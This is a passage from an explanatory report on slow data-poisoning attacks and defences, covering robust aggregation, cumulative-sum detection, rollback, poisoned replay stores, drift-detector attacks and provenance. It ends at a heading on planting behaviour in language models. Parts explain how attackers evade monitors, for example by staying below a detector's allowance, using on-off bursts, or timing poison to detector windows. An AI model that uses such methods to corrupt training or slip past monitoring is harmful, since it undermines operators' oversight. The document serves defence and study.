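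These results are consistent with the convergence proof for centred clipping, which covers attacker shares up to 10%, half the share in the experiments, and assumes a clipping radius matched to the noise. But they show that the method was less safe at a 20% share than the good results against earlier attacks suggested.

The proposed repair, *sequential clipping*, makes the centre harder to predict. The server sorts participants by how closely their reports align with the previous result, then randomly forms small groups that each contain a mix of alignments. It clips the first group's average around the old centre, moves the centre to the result, clips the next group's average around that, and so on. An attacker does not know which group a report will land in, or where the centre will be by then. With a momentum of 0.9, this brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to the level without attackers.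 It works less well when several attackers land in one group, and it was not tested against an attack designed to exploit the grouping.

### When honest participants disagree

Momentum averages out differences between honest participants only if those differences are random and change every round. In federated learning, many of them are permanent. Phones in different countries hold text in different languages, so their gradients still differ after averaging over time. If half of the honest variance in the example comes from such lasting differences, momentum of 0.9 reduces the standard deviation only to about 0.73, and the attackers can still shift the median by 0.23, which is more than enough to reverse the signal.

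Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, worked out exactly what momentum can and cannot remove. They describe an aggregation rule by a number *κ*, such that the squared error of its result is never more than *κ* times the honest variance. No rule can have a *κ* below *m*/(*n* − 2*m*), which is a third when 20 of 100 participants are malicious. Up to constants, training without momentum then leaves an error of

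*κ*(*σ*² + *G*²) / (1 − *κB*²)

where *σ*² is the random noise, *G* measures lasting differences between participants, and *B* measures differences that shrink as the overall gradient does. Momentum removes *σ*² from this formula, and *G*² stays. Ruan and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds, so a cleverer analysis of the same methods could not improve the result by more than a constant factor.

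Their experiments fit the theory. They trained classifiers with 17 participants, 4 of them malicious, and used an average over only the honest participants as a baseline. Momentum improved accuracy under every attack they tried, including the hidden shift. But when participants held different data, accuracy still fell short of that baseline, even when nobody attacked.

Averaging the updates in small groups before applying the robust rule is a partial solution because it brings the inputs closer together, but each malicious update then contaminates its whole group. If a fifth of the participants are malicious and the server pairs them at random, about 36% of the pairs contain at least one attacker. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) show in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* that the permanent error vanishes if one model can fit everyone's data at once, which is more likely with very large models,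 because the honest gradients then all approach zero together.

### When only a few take part in each round

The guarantees also assume that attackers are a minority among the participants whose updates the server is combining, which is not the same as a minority of everyone registered. Phones go offline, and servers often ask only a small sample to take part. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, calculate how often a sample breaks the assumption. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server picks 10 participants at random, attackers make up at least half of the sample in about 3.3% of rounds. Over 100 independent rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is

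1 − (1 − 0.033)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

With samples of 50, it happens in only about one round in half a million. Maric and Abbas stress that the guarantee no longer applies in such a round, but that the round does not necessarily damage the model.

Attackers can gain influence by choosing when to participate. If they make up 10% of the population and are always available, while each honest participant is available a fifth of the time, their share of the active participants averages about 36%. They can raise that share further by waiting for rounds with few participants. Maric and Abbas recommend that the server postpone any round with too few updates, and limit the weight of participants who take part far more often than honest ones normally do.

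Otsuka and colleagues instead keep absent participants in the calculation. The server stores each participant's latest momentum, shrinks it a little in each round the participant misses, and applies the robust rule to the whole population, so attackers remain a minority even when they dominate one round's sample. In a test on CIFAR-10, 20% of the 25 participants were malicious, and each participant had a 10% chance of joining a given round. Two standard methods collapsed within the first pass through the data, even with robust aggregation. The new method kept learning and was the most accurate in most settings, although it did poorly with some aggregation rules. It also requires the server to store one full-sized update per participant, which takes a lot of storage for a large model with many contributors.

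Methods other than momentum can also reduce the noise in honest updates. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) reports that one of them, Byz-VR-MARINA, has the best convergence guarantees so far. In Otsuka and colleagues' tests, a version adapted to partial participation stayed stable in many settings where the standard methods collapsed, but it was less accurate than their own method and needed careful tuning.

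### An open training run in practice

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that many separate participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave, and a blockchain-based system rewarded participants for the computing power they contributed. A validator sampled updates, measured how much each one reduced the model's error on a small batch of text, and kept a ranking of participants across rounds. To discourage copying, it also assigned text to each participant and gave a negative score to anyone whose update helped more on other text than on the assigned text. The system then scaled the selected updates relative to their median length and took a plain average, rather than using a median or Krum to combine them.

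This combination fits the hidden-shift results. Plain averaging dilutes small shifts better than the robust rules do, and scaling the updates removes its main weakness, which is that one participant can skew the average with an enormous update. The persistent ranking supplies the history that the theorem requires, but it measures usefulness, and an update shifted slightly in a harmful direction can still reduce the error. Checking that participants trained on their assigned text may also limit what an attacker can send. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, attackers who can send arbitrary updates harm a model's performance on new data more than attackers who can only poison their own data.

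The finished model performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text, so open participation did not prevent a good result. We cannot tell from benchmark scores how the run would have gone if a fifth of its participants had coordinated a small shift in every round.

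## Detecting a slow change from its accumulated effect, and undoing it

Screens, caps and robust aggregation all let some change through, so an operator also needs to measure how much has built up. The operator can do this by comparing the current model with one from before the attack, because the change from one model to the next may be too small to detect. Suppose an attack lowers a model's accuracy from 90% by 0.1 percentage points a day, and the operator tests the model every day on 1,000 new questions. By chance alone, the difference between two days' scores has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a one-day drop of 0.1 points is too small to stand out, however long the attack has run. But by the sixtieth day accuracy is 6 points below where it started, which a comparison with the earlier model would show clearly.

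That older model is a trusted reference, and it works only if nobody updates it. An operator who replaces it with the latest model every month accepts another 3 points of damage as normal each time.

The US National Security Agency and other government agencies published joint guidance on protecting AI data (NSA, 2025). According to CPO Magazine, the guidance treats a slow decline in accuracy as a sign of drift and sharp changes as a sign of poisoning. The Boiling Frog attack looks like drift by this test. *Securing AI Data Across The Lifecycle*, a summary of the same guidance, also advises comparing incoming data with the training baseline, which is fixed. An operator who followed both pieces of advice could detect a slow attack and then dismiss it as drift.

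### The cumulative sum test

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published the standard test for small, lasting shifts in 1954. It works as follows:

1. Use trusted data to find the normal mean and standard deviation of some quantity, such as the daily error rate.
2. Express each new reading as *x*, the number of standard deviations it lies above that mean.
3. Subtract an *allowance* *k*, add the result to a running sum *S*, and reset the sum to zero if it becomes negative:

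   new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *x* − *k*)

4. Raise an alarm when *S* exceeds the *alarm level* *h*.

A second sum, with the sign of *x* reversed, detects downward shifts. The allowance makes the sum fall on average when nothing is wrong. Resetting the sum to zero whenever it goes negative stops a long quiet period from pushing it so low that a later attack would take longer to detect. The allowance is usually half the shift the operator wants to detect.

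*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with *k* = 0.5 and an alarm level of *h* = 5. The mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth reading. From the eighth reading to the twelfth, the sum is 1.6, 3.0, 4.3, 4.98 and 5.9, so the alarm comes on the fifth reading after the change. None of the readings would have looked suspicious alone, and the largest came before the change.

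With these settings, the pair of sums gives a false alarm about once every 465 readings. On average, it detects a shift of 1 standard deviation after about 10 readings and a shift of 0.5 after 38. A test that judges each reading separately, with an alarm at 3 standard deviations, takes 44 and 155 readings to detect the same shifts and gives slightly more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, attribute the difference to the information such a test loses by ignoring past readings. The single-reading test is faster only for large shifts, of about 3 standard deviations or more.

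### How long detection takes

Let *d* be the shift per input, in standard deviations, and let *G* be the average number of inputs between false alarms. If the noise follows a bell curve, a reading *x* is e^(*d*(*x* − *d*/2)) times as likely with the shift as without it. The logarithm of this ratio is *d* × (*x* − *k*), with *k* = *d*/2. Apart from the constant factor *d*, the test adds up these logarithms, which measure the evidence for a shift.

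Once the attack starts, *x* averages *d*, so each input adds *d*²/2 to the evidence on average. An alarm level of ln *G* on this scale keeps false alarms at least *G* inputs apart on average. Dividing one by the other gives the standard approximation:

detection delay ≈ 2 ln(*G*) / *d*²

Xie and colleagues' survey gives the theorem behind it. As *G* grows, the ratio of the cumulative sum test's delay to the shortest delay possible under the same false-alarm limit approaches 1.

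The delay before the alarm is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so an attacker who makes the shift a tenth as large has a hundred times as long. If the effects of the inputs add up, the weaker attack does ten times the damage before it is detected. The table shows this for *G* = 1,000,000, along with a more accurate calculation.

| Shift per input | Delay by the standard formula | Damage by then | More accurate delay | Damage by then |
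|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 inputs | 55 | 86 inputs | 43 |
| 0.05 | 11,000 inputs | 550 | 4,900 inputs | 245 |

The more accurate figures use formulas that Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, proved exact in the limit of very small shifts. The alarm level *b*, on the evidence scale, solves

e^*b* − *b* − 1 = *G* *d*²/2

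and the delay is (e^(−*b*) + *b* − 1) / (*d*²/2). For a shift of 0.05, an alarm level of ln *G* turns out to be far too cautious, since it would produce a false alarm only about once in 800 million inputs. Lowering it from 13.8 to 7.1 brings false alarms back to one in a million and more than halves the delay. The weaker attack still does nearly six times as much damage as the stronger one.

The Fraunhofer web server receives 14,500 requests a day, so 4,900 inputs arrive in about eight hours, and one false alarm per million inputs means one every ten weeks. An abrupt change takes far less data to detect. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to detecting when a language model starts making things up, and calculates a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens if one false alarm per 100 tokens is acceptable.

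The calculation assumes independent readings, a known mean, and an attack that starts at full strength and stays constant. Real traffic rises and falls over the day, which makes neighbouring readings alike and false alarms more common unless the operator first subtracts the daily pattern. The mean also has to be known precisely, because a test for a shift of 0.05 has an allowance of only 0.025, and an average over 1,600 trusted inputs has a typical error just as large. With 40,000 trusted inputs, the error falls to 0.005. Even then, a genuine change in the world can also trigger the alarm.

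### Staying below the allowance

The delays in the table also assume that the test is tuned to the size of the attacker's shift, but the attacker chooses that size. A test designed for a shift of 0.5 has an allowance of 0.25. If the attacker shifts the inputs by only 0.05, the sum falls by 0.2 per input on average, and an alarm comes only when noise pushes the sum over the alarm level. By the same kind of approximation, that takes about 150,000 inputs, thirty times as many as with a test tuned to 0.05.

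An attacker who can set the monitored value exactly can avoid an alarm indefinitely by keeping that value at or below the allowance, because the sum then cannot rise. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, analyse an attacker who replaces the sensor readings of an industrial process. In their worst case, the attacker also knows the current sum, raises it to the alarm level in one large step, and then keeps the monitored value exactly at the allowance. The large step is difficult in practice because calculating the sum requires every reading since the test began. But an attacker who skips that step and stays at the allowance doesn't need to know the sum.

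The cumulative sum still constrains such an attacker more than a test of single readings does. By Murguia and Ruths' formula, the long-run limit on the attacker's distortion is about 1.5 to 2.1 times higher under the single-reading test, for two sensors and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%.

Most attackers control only some of a learning system's inputs, so noise from the honest inputs remains. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) points out that an attacker can then control the sum only on average. It also describes an on-off attack, which pauses to let the sum fall before it gets too high. With an allowance of 0.25, an attacker who pushes by 0.5 has to pause about half the time to keep the average push within the allowance.

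A sensible response is to run several sums at once, each tuned to a shift of a different size. Three tests that each raise a false alarm every 3 million inputs together raise about one per million, and the delay in detecting a shift of 0.05 rises only from 4,900 inputs to about 5,800. But Ramtin and colleagues show that if the shift is around 1/√*G*, where *G* is the usual number of inputs before a false alarm, the delay of even the best test grows in proportion to *G*. With *G* = 1,000,000 and a shift of 0.001, a perfectly tuned test takes about 560,000 inputs, more than half of *G*. Demanding fewer false alarms therefore gives a patient attacker more time before detection.

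### What to monitor

Because an attack can stay below the allowance for one quantity, the operator should monitor several, including the state of the model itself:

- errors on trusted test questions, by topic and by type of error
- how often the current model and a saved one disagree on a fixed sample of inputs, which requires no labels
- the average of the accepted inputs, measured in directions that matter, such as towards a known exploit
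- the total effect of each source's contributions since it joined

Scoring each topic separately matters because a gradual attack may have a narrow target. If a test has 50 questions on each of 20 topics, and accuracy on one topic falls from 90% to 60%, the overall score drops by only 1.5 points, which is about how much scores differ by chance between two sets of questions. The 30-point drop within the topic is nearly four times the standard deviation of chance differences in that topic's score.

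Using the same questions every time also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the current model gets 40 wrong that the saved model got right, and 15 right that the saved model got wrong. The net loss of 25 is more than three times its standard deviation of about 7. With a different set of 1,000 questions for each model, the same fall of 2.5 points would be less than twice its standard deviation.

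Fixed questions have to stay secret, since an attacker who knows them can leave those answers alone and change the rest. The operator should write them or take them from unpublished data, store them away from the training system, and let few people see results for individual questions. The system must not learn from the test, so the operator should test a copy of the model with learning and memory switched off. The operator should also keep a reserve set of questions and use it only a few times a year. If the model does well on the routine set but has got worse on the reserve set, the routine set has probably leaked.

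### Saving models and going back

An alarm is of little use if every saved model dates from after the attack began. Saved models have to go back much further than the expected detection delay, because individual delays can be several times the average. Frequent saves also matter, because restoring a model from long before the attack discards what the system learned from honest data in between.

Spacing the saves unevenly achieves both. The operator keeps models from roughly 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to about a million inputs ago, which takes only 11 copies. Whenever the attack began in that period, some saved model is older than the attack but not much more than twice as old. The operator should also keep the original model permanently. The inputs since each save are worth keeping too, with their sources and times, so that the operator can retrain the restored model on the good ones.

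A first estimate of when the attack began is just after the cumulative sum was last at zero. In the worked example, this gives the second reading, although the mean changed at the eighth. Rolling back to an estimate that is too early discards some honest learning but leaves no poison in the model. The estimate can also be too late if an attacker starts below the allowance and pushes harder later, as in an escalating Boiling Frog attack, because the sum may return to zero many times during the early phase. The operator should then also compare models from before the estimated start with the trusted reference.

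Pang and colleagues' attack on an image classifier shows that a model can be damaged before it visibly fails. The preparatory updates had gradually made the model fragile, so restoring it from just before its collapse would bring back its accuracy but also that fragility.

If the operator has refitted the screen and its settings on data from the attack, they have to be rolled back as well. The attacker may well still be active after the restart, so it makes sense to start the cumulative sum at half the alarm level instead of zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that this head start cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of 1 standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

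### Finding and removing the responsible inputs

Restoring an earlier save of the model undoes the damage, but training again on the same inputs would repeat it. The operator can score each input received since that save by how far it pushes the model in the direction the model has moved. In a gradual attack, a single input's score is very weak evidence of whether that input is part of the attack. If attack inputs push 0.05 standard deviations further than honest ones on average, an attack input scores above the honest average 52% of the time, compared with 50% for an honest input.

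Totals for each source are more informative. Over 10,000 inputs from one source, the extra push adds up to 500, while chance contributes about 100 in either direction. But if the attacker divides those inputs among 100 fake accounts, each account's total is only 5 higher, against a chance variation of 10. The operator then has to group accounts by other evidence, such as shared addresses, similar timing or near-identical content. If a single group is responsible, retraining from the clean save with half the suspect groups left out shows which half contains it, and six rounds of this can find it among 64. If the attack is spread across many groups, it may be safer to discard every unchecked input from the period.

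Source totals also need a trusted reference. In the earlier example of distributed training, the attackers' reports of −0.3 moved the median from +0.1 to about −0.22. Honest participants then differed from the median by 0.32 on average and attackers by only 0.08, so running sums measured against the median would flag the honest participants. If the server could calculate the correct value from its own trusted data, a sum with an allowance of 0.2 would flag the attackers after about 140 rounds, with one false alarm per million reports. By then the attack would have moved the parameter to about −31 instead of +14, so the server would still need to restore an earlier model.

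Deleting an input from storage does not remove its effect on the model. A spam filter that counts words can remove that effect exactly by subtracting the message's words from its counts. Kloft and Laskov's centroid detector is harder to repair because it rejected some honest points during the attack. The operator has to restore the old centroid and process all the honest inputs again, including the rejected ones. If the attack has stopped and the detector uses the simple window of 1,000 points, the poison fades by itself to less than 1% of its original weight after 5,000 further inputs. Poison in a neural network is not guaranteed to fade, so the reliable method is to retrain from a clean saved copy without the suspect inputs.

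### Stored examples can carry the poison forward

Many systems that learn continually store old examples and mix them into each new round of training, because otherwise the model forgets what it learned earlier. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an intrusion detector that learned new types of attack in four stages. The detector's final accuracy was 0.5% without stored examples and 99.5% with a store holding 1% of the training records of each type.

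They then assumed an attacker who could write to the store. When the attacker gave every stored example a wrong label, accuracy fell to 0.5% again, even with the 1% store. The model therefore depends heavily on its store, but this result does not show that 1% poisoned data is enough to ruin a model, because the attacker had corrupted all the stored examples. Anyone checking accuracy would also notice the drop immediately.

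A backdoor was much harder to see. The attacker changed the packet timings of some stored examples and labelled them harmless, so the detector learned to let through malicious traffic with those timings. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, while Ariffin and colleagues estimated that the attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time. That range excludes three of their nine estimates, which exceeded 100% because their calculation was flawed, so the exact rate is uncertain. An average that gives each type of traffic equal weight fell from 0.996 to 0.893 with the largest store, which is another reason to monitor types separately.

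If an operator restores a clean model but leaves a poisoned store in place, the next update will poison the model again. The store should have its own backups, saved at the same times as the model, and a log of every change to an example or its label. Ariffin and colleagues also recommend rechecking the stored labels and features periodically. For a store of a few thousand examples, staff can check a random sample by hand, but they could miss a trigger hidden in the timings if they look only at the labels.

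## Telling an attack from a genuine change in the world

A cumulative sum test can show that data has changed, but not why. If traffic on a link has grown by 5% a week for ten weeks, the cause may be a popular new video service or an attacker sending chaff. The operator wants the detector to learn from the first and ignore the second, but the readings may be the same in both cases.

When an attack and a genuine change produce the same readings, no algorithm that looks only at the readings can get both cases right. Suppose a learner has settled on a value of 0, and all the new readings indicate a value of Δ. If the learner moves a fraction *c* of the way, its error is *c*Δ if the change is an attack and (1 − *c*)Δ if it is genuine. Moving halfway minimizes the larger of these errors, at Δ/2.

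The problem remains when the attacker supplies only half the data. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) point out that if the fake half looks just like the real half except for a shifted average, the operator can't tell from the data which half is real. It helps if the attacker supplies a smaller share and the operator can assume that the majority is right. But genuine changes often start with a minority too, such as the first few people to receive a new kind of spam.

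The direction of a change can help show whether it is an attack. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) defines adversarial drift as change aimed at the classifier in use, whereas most drift detectors treat drift as independent of the classifier. A shift towards a known exploit is therefore more suspicious than one in a random direction. Direction is less useful for spam and malware, because spammers and malware writers genuinely change their products to get past the current filter, and the filter has to learn those changes.

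### When learning can survive poisoning

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan ask when a system that learns from one batch of data, or *task*, after another can still reach the right answer despite poisoning. They study *regularization-based* methods, which fit each new task but penalize moving away from the old model:

new model = the *w* that minimizes (average error on the new task) + ½ × (penalty for the distance between *w* and the old model)

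The operator can make the penalty stronger in some directions than in others and change it from task to task. If the penalty is infinite, the system ignores the task altogether.

Hu and Duan classify attacks by three properties:

- **Frequency.** An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total, so one task in a hundred is enough. It is infrequent if the number stays below some fixed limit however long the system runs.
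- **Strength.** The attacker has a budget for each task, which limits the average squared size of the alterations. The budget is bounded if it grows more slowly than the number of tasks. Any constant budget is therefore bounded.
- **Pattern.** The alterations may shift the average of the data, or they may cancel out on average, like noise.

| Frequency | Budget per task | Shifts the average? | Result |
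|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Converges with the first defence below |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Converges faster with the second defence below |

The first row is the one that matters most for gradual attacks, which typically push many batches slightly in the same direction. The proof uses a very simple learner. Each task supplies one noisy measurement of a fixed number, and the learner moves part of the way towards it:

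new estimate = *c* × old estimate + (1 − *c*) × measurement

A stronger penalty brings *c* closer to 1. The attacker adds the same amount Δ to every measurement. After *T* tasks, the expected error is

Δ + (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*_T) × (initial error − Δ)

If the product in the first bracket shrinks to zero, the error approaches Δ. If it does not, the learner never fully corrects its initial error, even without an attack. For example, let the true value be 10, the first estimate 0, *c* = 0.9 and Δ = 0.5. After 50 tasks the expected estimate is about 10.45 and still rising toward 10.5.

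This theorem shows only that, on some problems, no method of this type can guarantee convergence. It doesn't cover systems that store and replay old examples, which Hu and Duan include only as a comparison in their experiments. Replay would not help in the example above, because a true value of 10 with an attack of 0.5 produces exactly the same measurements as a true value of 10.5 with no attack. But the attacker in that example poisons every task. An attacker who poisoned a tenth of them would move a learner that weights all tasks equally by only Δ/10.

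Damage can be limited even when the learner fails to converge. The error in the example levels off at Δ, much as the displacement levels off in Kloft and Laskov's bounds for a fixed honest mean. To move the learner further, the attacker has to keep increasing the shift, as in the Boiling Frog attack.

Noise that averages to zero does lasting harm only if it keeps getting stronger. Averaging 1,000 tasks divides the variance of the noise by 1,000, so to cancel that benefit an attacker has to add noise with a variance of about 1,000 to each task.

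### Two defences for the other cases

*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* describes attackers who knew nothing about the model or the other tasks and poisoned only the current task, using standard image corruptions. They still damaged what the system had already learned and its ability to learn new tasks.

If the attacker poisons only a few tasks, the operator can try to find and reject them. A large change in the model is an obvious warning sign, but an ambiguous one. A poisoned task may be pulling a good model away, or a clean task may be pulling a damaged model back. Hu and Duan's first defence, *task-to-task verification*, combines the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of the model before them. For the simple learner with a constant *c*, the score is proportional to the size of

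latest update − *c* × previous update = (1 − *c*) × (latest measurement − previous measurement)

Suppose *c* is 0.5, the true value is 10, and an earlier attack has left the estimate at 14. Two clean measurements of 10 move it to 12 and then to 11. Both updates are large, but the score is zero because the two measurements agree. If the second measurement had been 20, the score would have been 5. A jump in the score does not reveal which of the two tasks was poisoned, so the system discards both updates and restores the model it had before them.

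Hu and Duan prove that this works for linear models when the attacker alters only the labels and the operator sets the alarm threshold from the known noise level. With *K* poisoned tasks out of *T*, the squared error is at most about *K*²/*T*, ignoring constants. An attack that stays just under the threshold can shift a task by about √*T*, but each task has only about 1/*T* of the weight in the final model, so the attack causes an error of about 1/√*T*. *K* such attacks can cause a total error of up to *K*/√*T*, and squaring this gives the bound. If the attacker poisons ten times as many tasks, the system needs a hundred times as many tasks in total to keep the same bound.

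The experiments divided the image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks each, with 500 images per task, and poisoned 10 of the tasks. The system raised an alarm whenever the score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores, and this caught every attack on both sets. On CIFAR-100, where only the last layer of a pretrained network was learning, accuracy looked stable under attack while the score peaked sharply. With the defence, accuracy stayed close to its attack-free level, while two standard methods without the defence learned more slowly.

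These attacks were large and abrupt. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 numbers that describe an image. A slower attack could get past the same rule. A score that rose by 40% with each task would never exceed 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores, but after ten tasks it would be 29 times its starting value.

The score also compares only neighbouring tasks, so a sudden, lasting change causes just one rejection in the algorithm as written. The system then compares the new tasks with each other and accepts them because they are consistent, whether or not the change is genuine.

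If every task is poisoned, rejecting the poisoned tasks would leave nothing to learn from. If the alterations average out to zero and stay bounded, a suitable method still converges, and the aim is to make it converge faster. The attacker does the most harm by adding noise in directions the data contains little information about. In the bound for an earlier method, the error can be a hundred times larger in a direction with a hundredth of the information. Hu and Duan's second defence strengthens the penalty along the most vulnerable directions until the attacker gains equally from all of them. This makes the model learn more cautiously in those directions.

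The proof that this is faster covers only the special case where the same directions remain vulnerable throughout. The bound on the error falls in proportion to 1/*T* with or without the defence, so the improvement is a constant factor. In a test on CIFAR-100 with noise in every task, the defence sped up learning and reduced the loss of accuracy. Hu and Duan also tested iCaRL, a method that replays stored examples. It did better than ordinary regularization when 10 tasks were poisoned, because replaying clean examples limited how far the model shifted, but much worse when every task was poisoned.

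### Attacks on drift detectors

Many systems adapt only when a drift detector raises an alarm, which makes the detector a target too. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which a warning from the detector makes the system start collecting recent data and an alarm makes it replace its classifier with one trained on that data. An attacker who causes a false alarm can get the system to train a new classifier on poisoned data. During a genuine change, the attacker can instead delay the adaptation by sending examples that contradict the change. Either attack can also waste the time of the people who label unusual examples.

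Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing detectors cannot tell an attack from a genuine change because they measure how much the data has changed without examining what the new data contains. They instead train a small neural network to reconstruct recent examples and track the trend in its errors. To make the network harder to poison, they reduce the influence of extreme examples on its training and switch off inputs that look like noise.

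They compared the new detector with five existing ones on 12 data streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million examples. In one set of tests they gave random wrong labels to between 5% and 25% of examples, and in another they inserted up to 100 fake clusters of 250 examples each. With enough fake clusters, accuracy fell below random guessing for all five existing detectors, although 100 clusters make up at most about 2.5% of a stream. The new detector ranked first on every stream, but the size of its lead is unclear because the formula for the paper's main score measures lost accuracy while the tables treat higher scores as better.

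None of these attacks was designed to beat the new detector. Korycki and Krawczyk also assume that genuine drift becomes increasingly common in the stream, while attacks are intermittent and make up a small part of it. But a patient attacker can sustain an attack, which would make it look more like genuine drift.

An attacker can also exploit a detector's timing. Most detectors compare two windows of data, for example the last 100 inputs and the 100 before them. If a pattern repeats exactly every 100 inputs, both windows always contain the same mix. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved that such a detector misses the pattern whatever measure of difference it uses, and their experiments agreed with the theory in all but one case. Adding a second detector with different windows helps, because an attack must then evade both. But detectors with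 windows of 100 and 150 inputs both miss a pattern that repeats every 50. An attacker could time bursts of poison to fit the windows, though the first bursts might raise an alarm unless the attacker phased them in slowly.

Operators can use the same blind spot. When Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, a detector with one-day windows raised alarms at weekends, when people use water differently. With one-week windows, it ignored the weekly cycle and mainly detected the leak.

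In malware detection, an attacker may have to fool both the classifier and the drift detector. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, staff inspect the 500 files that the drift detector ranks as most unusual, which in one dataset is about 8% of the files from the month tested. They block any malware they find, so a malicious file has to look harmless to the classifier and ordinary to the drift detector. The attacker knows only a tenth of the original training data and uses it to build imitation models for designing the attack. As the changes to the malicious files grew larger, changes designed on an imitation classifier lost their effect against the CADE drift detector faster than changes designed on an imitation of CADE's network.

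The drift detector also helps choose the training data, because the operator retrains on the most unusual files. An attacker can exploit this to get poison selected. The attacker uploads harmless files that contain an unusual pattern, and staff correctly label them harmless. The retrained classifier then treats the pattern as a sign of a harmless file, and the attacker adds it to malware. This is a backdoor rather than a gradual attack, but it shows that correctly labelled data can still be unsafe. With the smallest alteration tested on one dataset, 78% of malware got past the classifier without any poisoning, and 86% did after it had trained on 1,000 poisoned files. These figures do not account for the drift detector.

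A drift alarm is weak evidence of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested a common drift detector on poisoned data from internet-connected devices, and only a small fraction of its alarms coincided with the poisoning.

### Evidence from outside the data

To tell an attack from a genuine change, the operator needs information that the attacker could not have produced. The kind of information depends on what has changed. The right answers may have changed, so that a message that used to be spam is now legitimate, or the answers may be the same but the mix of inputs different.

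A few verified labels can be enough to tell whether the right answers have really changed. Suppose user reports suggest that 30% of messages containing a certain phrase are now legitimate, up from 5%. Staff can check 50 of these messages, chosen at random. They should find about 15 legitimate ones if the reports are right and two or three if nothing has changed, and sampling error will rarely make one case look like the other.

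Charikar and colleagues develop this idea into a general method. Even when most of the data is fake, an algorithm can often produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is approximately right. The number of verified examples needed to choose from a list of *m* candidates grows only with the logarithm of *m*. The chosen answer can still be inaccurate if the candidates are only rough estimates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) describes as an open question how best to combine a few verified points with a lot of doubtful data.

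The number of verified examples needed also depends on how far apart the candidates are. Suppose the candidates are averages of 10 and 13, and single readings have a standard deviation of 1. The average of four verified readings will then be closer to the wrong candidate about once in 740 tries. If the candidates are 10 and 10.1, the same reliability requires 3,600 readings. Verified readings are therefore more useful for testing the accumulated change than for testing each small step.

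Verified labels cannot show whether a change in the mix of inputs is genuine, because an attacker can send an unusual number of correctly labelled examples. *Provenance*, a record of where each input came from, is more useful here. An attack is less likely if traffic is growing among hundreds of long-standing customers than if all the growth comes from one node, although a genuine change can also start in one place.

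Provenance can also show whether someone has altered an input since a trusted party last saw it. Many image collections are lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can replace the picture. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) recommends publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. But the hash also changes when a website harmlessly resizes or recompresses a picture. Of 3.3 million images collected in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can design replacement images that still match.

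Another option is *delayed acceptance*, or holding new data for a while before learning from it. For English Wikipedia, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimates that editors make about half of their reversions within five minutes of the edit, and 90% within a day. Holding a copy of the site for a day and then applying corrections from trusted moderators would therefore remove most vandalism. The delay helps only if somebody notices the problem in the meantime. Editors may take longer on rarely visited pages, and they may never notice slow changes that look reasonable to people but mislead a model.

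The operator can also check a reading against an independent measurement. If a sensor in an industrial plant shows that a tank is nearly empty, a flow meter on the inlet pipe should show that little water has gone in. An attacker then has to falsify both readings consistently. This does not help if both sensors are connected to the same compromised controller.

The most convincing evidence often comes from checking directly whether the change happened. At the plant, someone can look inside the tank. A network operator can call the owner of a new video service, and can also check for the completed connections and paying customers that a real service should have but junk traffic doesn't need.

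## Protecting the training data and user feedback of language models

The developer of a language model cannot check most of its training data this directly, because there is far more text than anyone could read. Most of it comes from the public web and is used for *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. An outsider can therefore influence a future model by publishing text where web crawlers will find it. Many developers also train deployed models on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up, so each user has a small influence on the next version. Both routes change the model's parameters, unlike planted notes or messages.

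### Planting a behaviour with 250 documents

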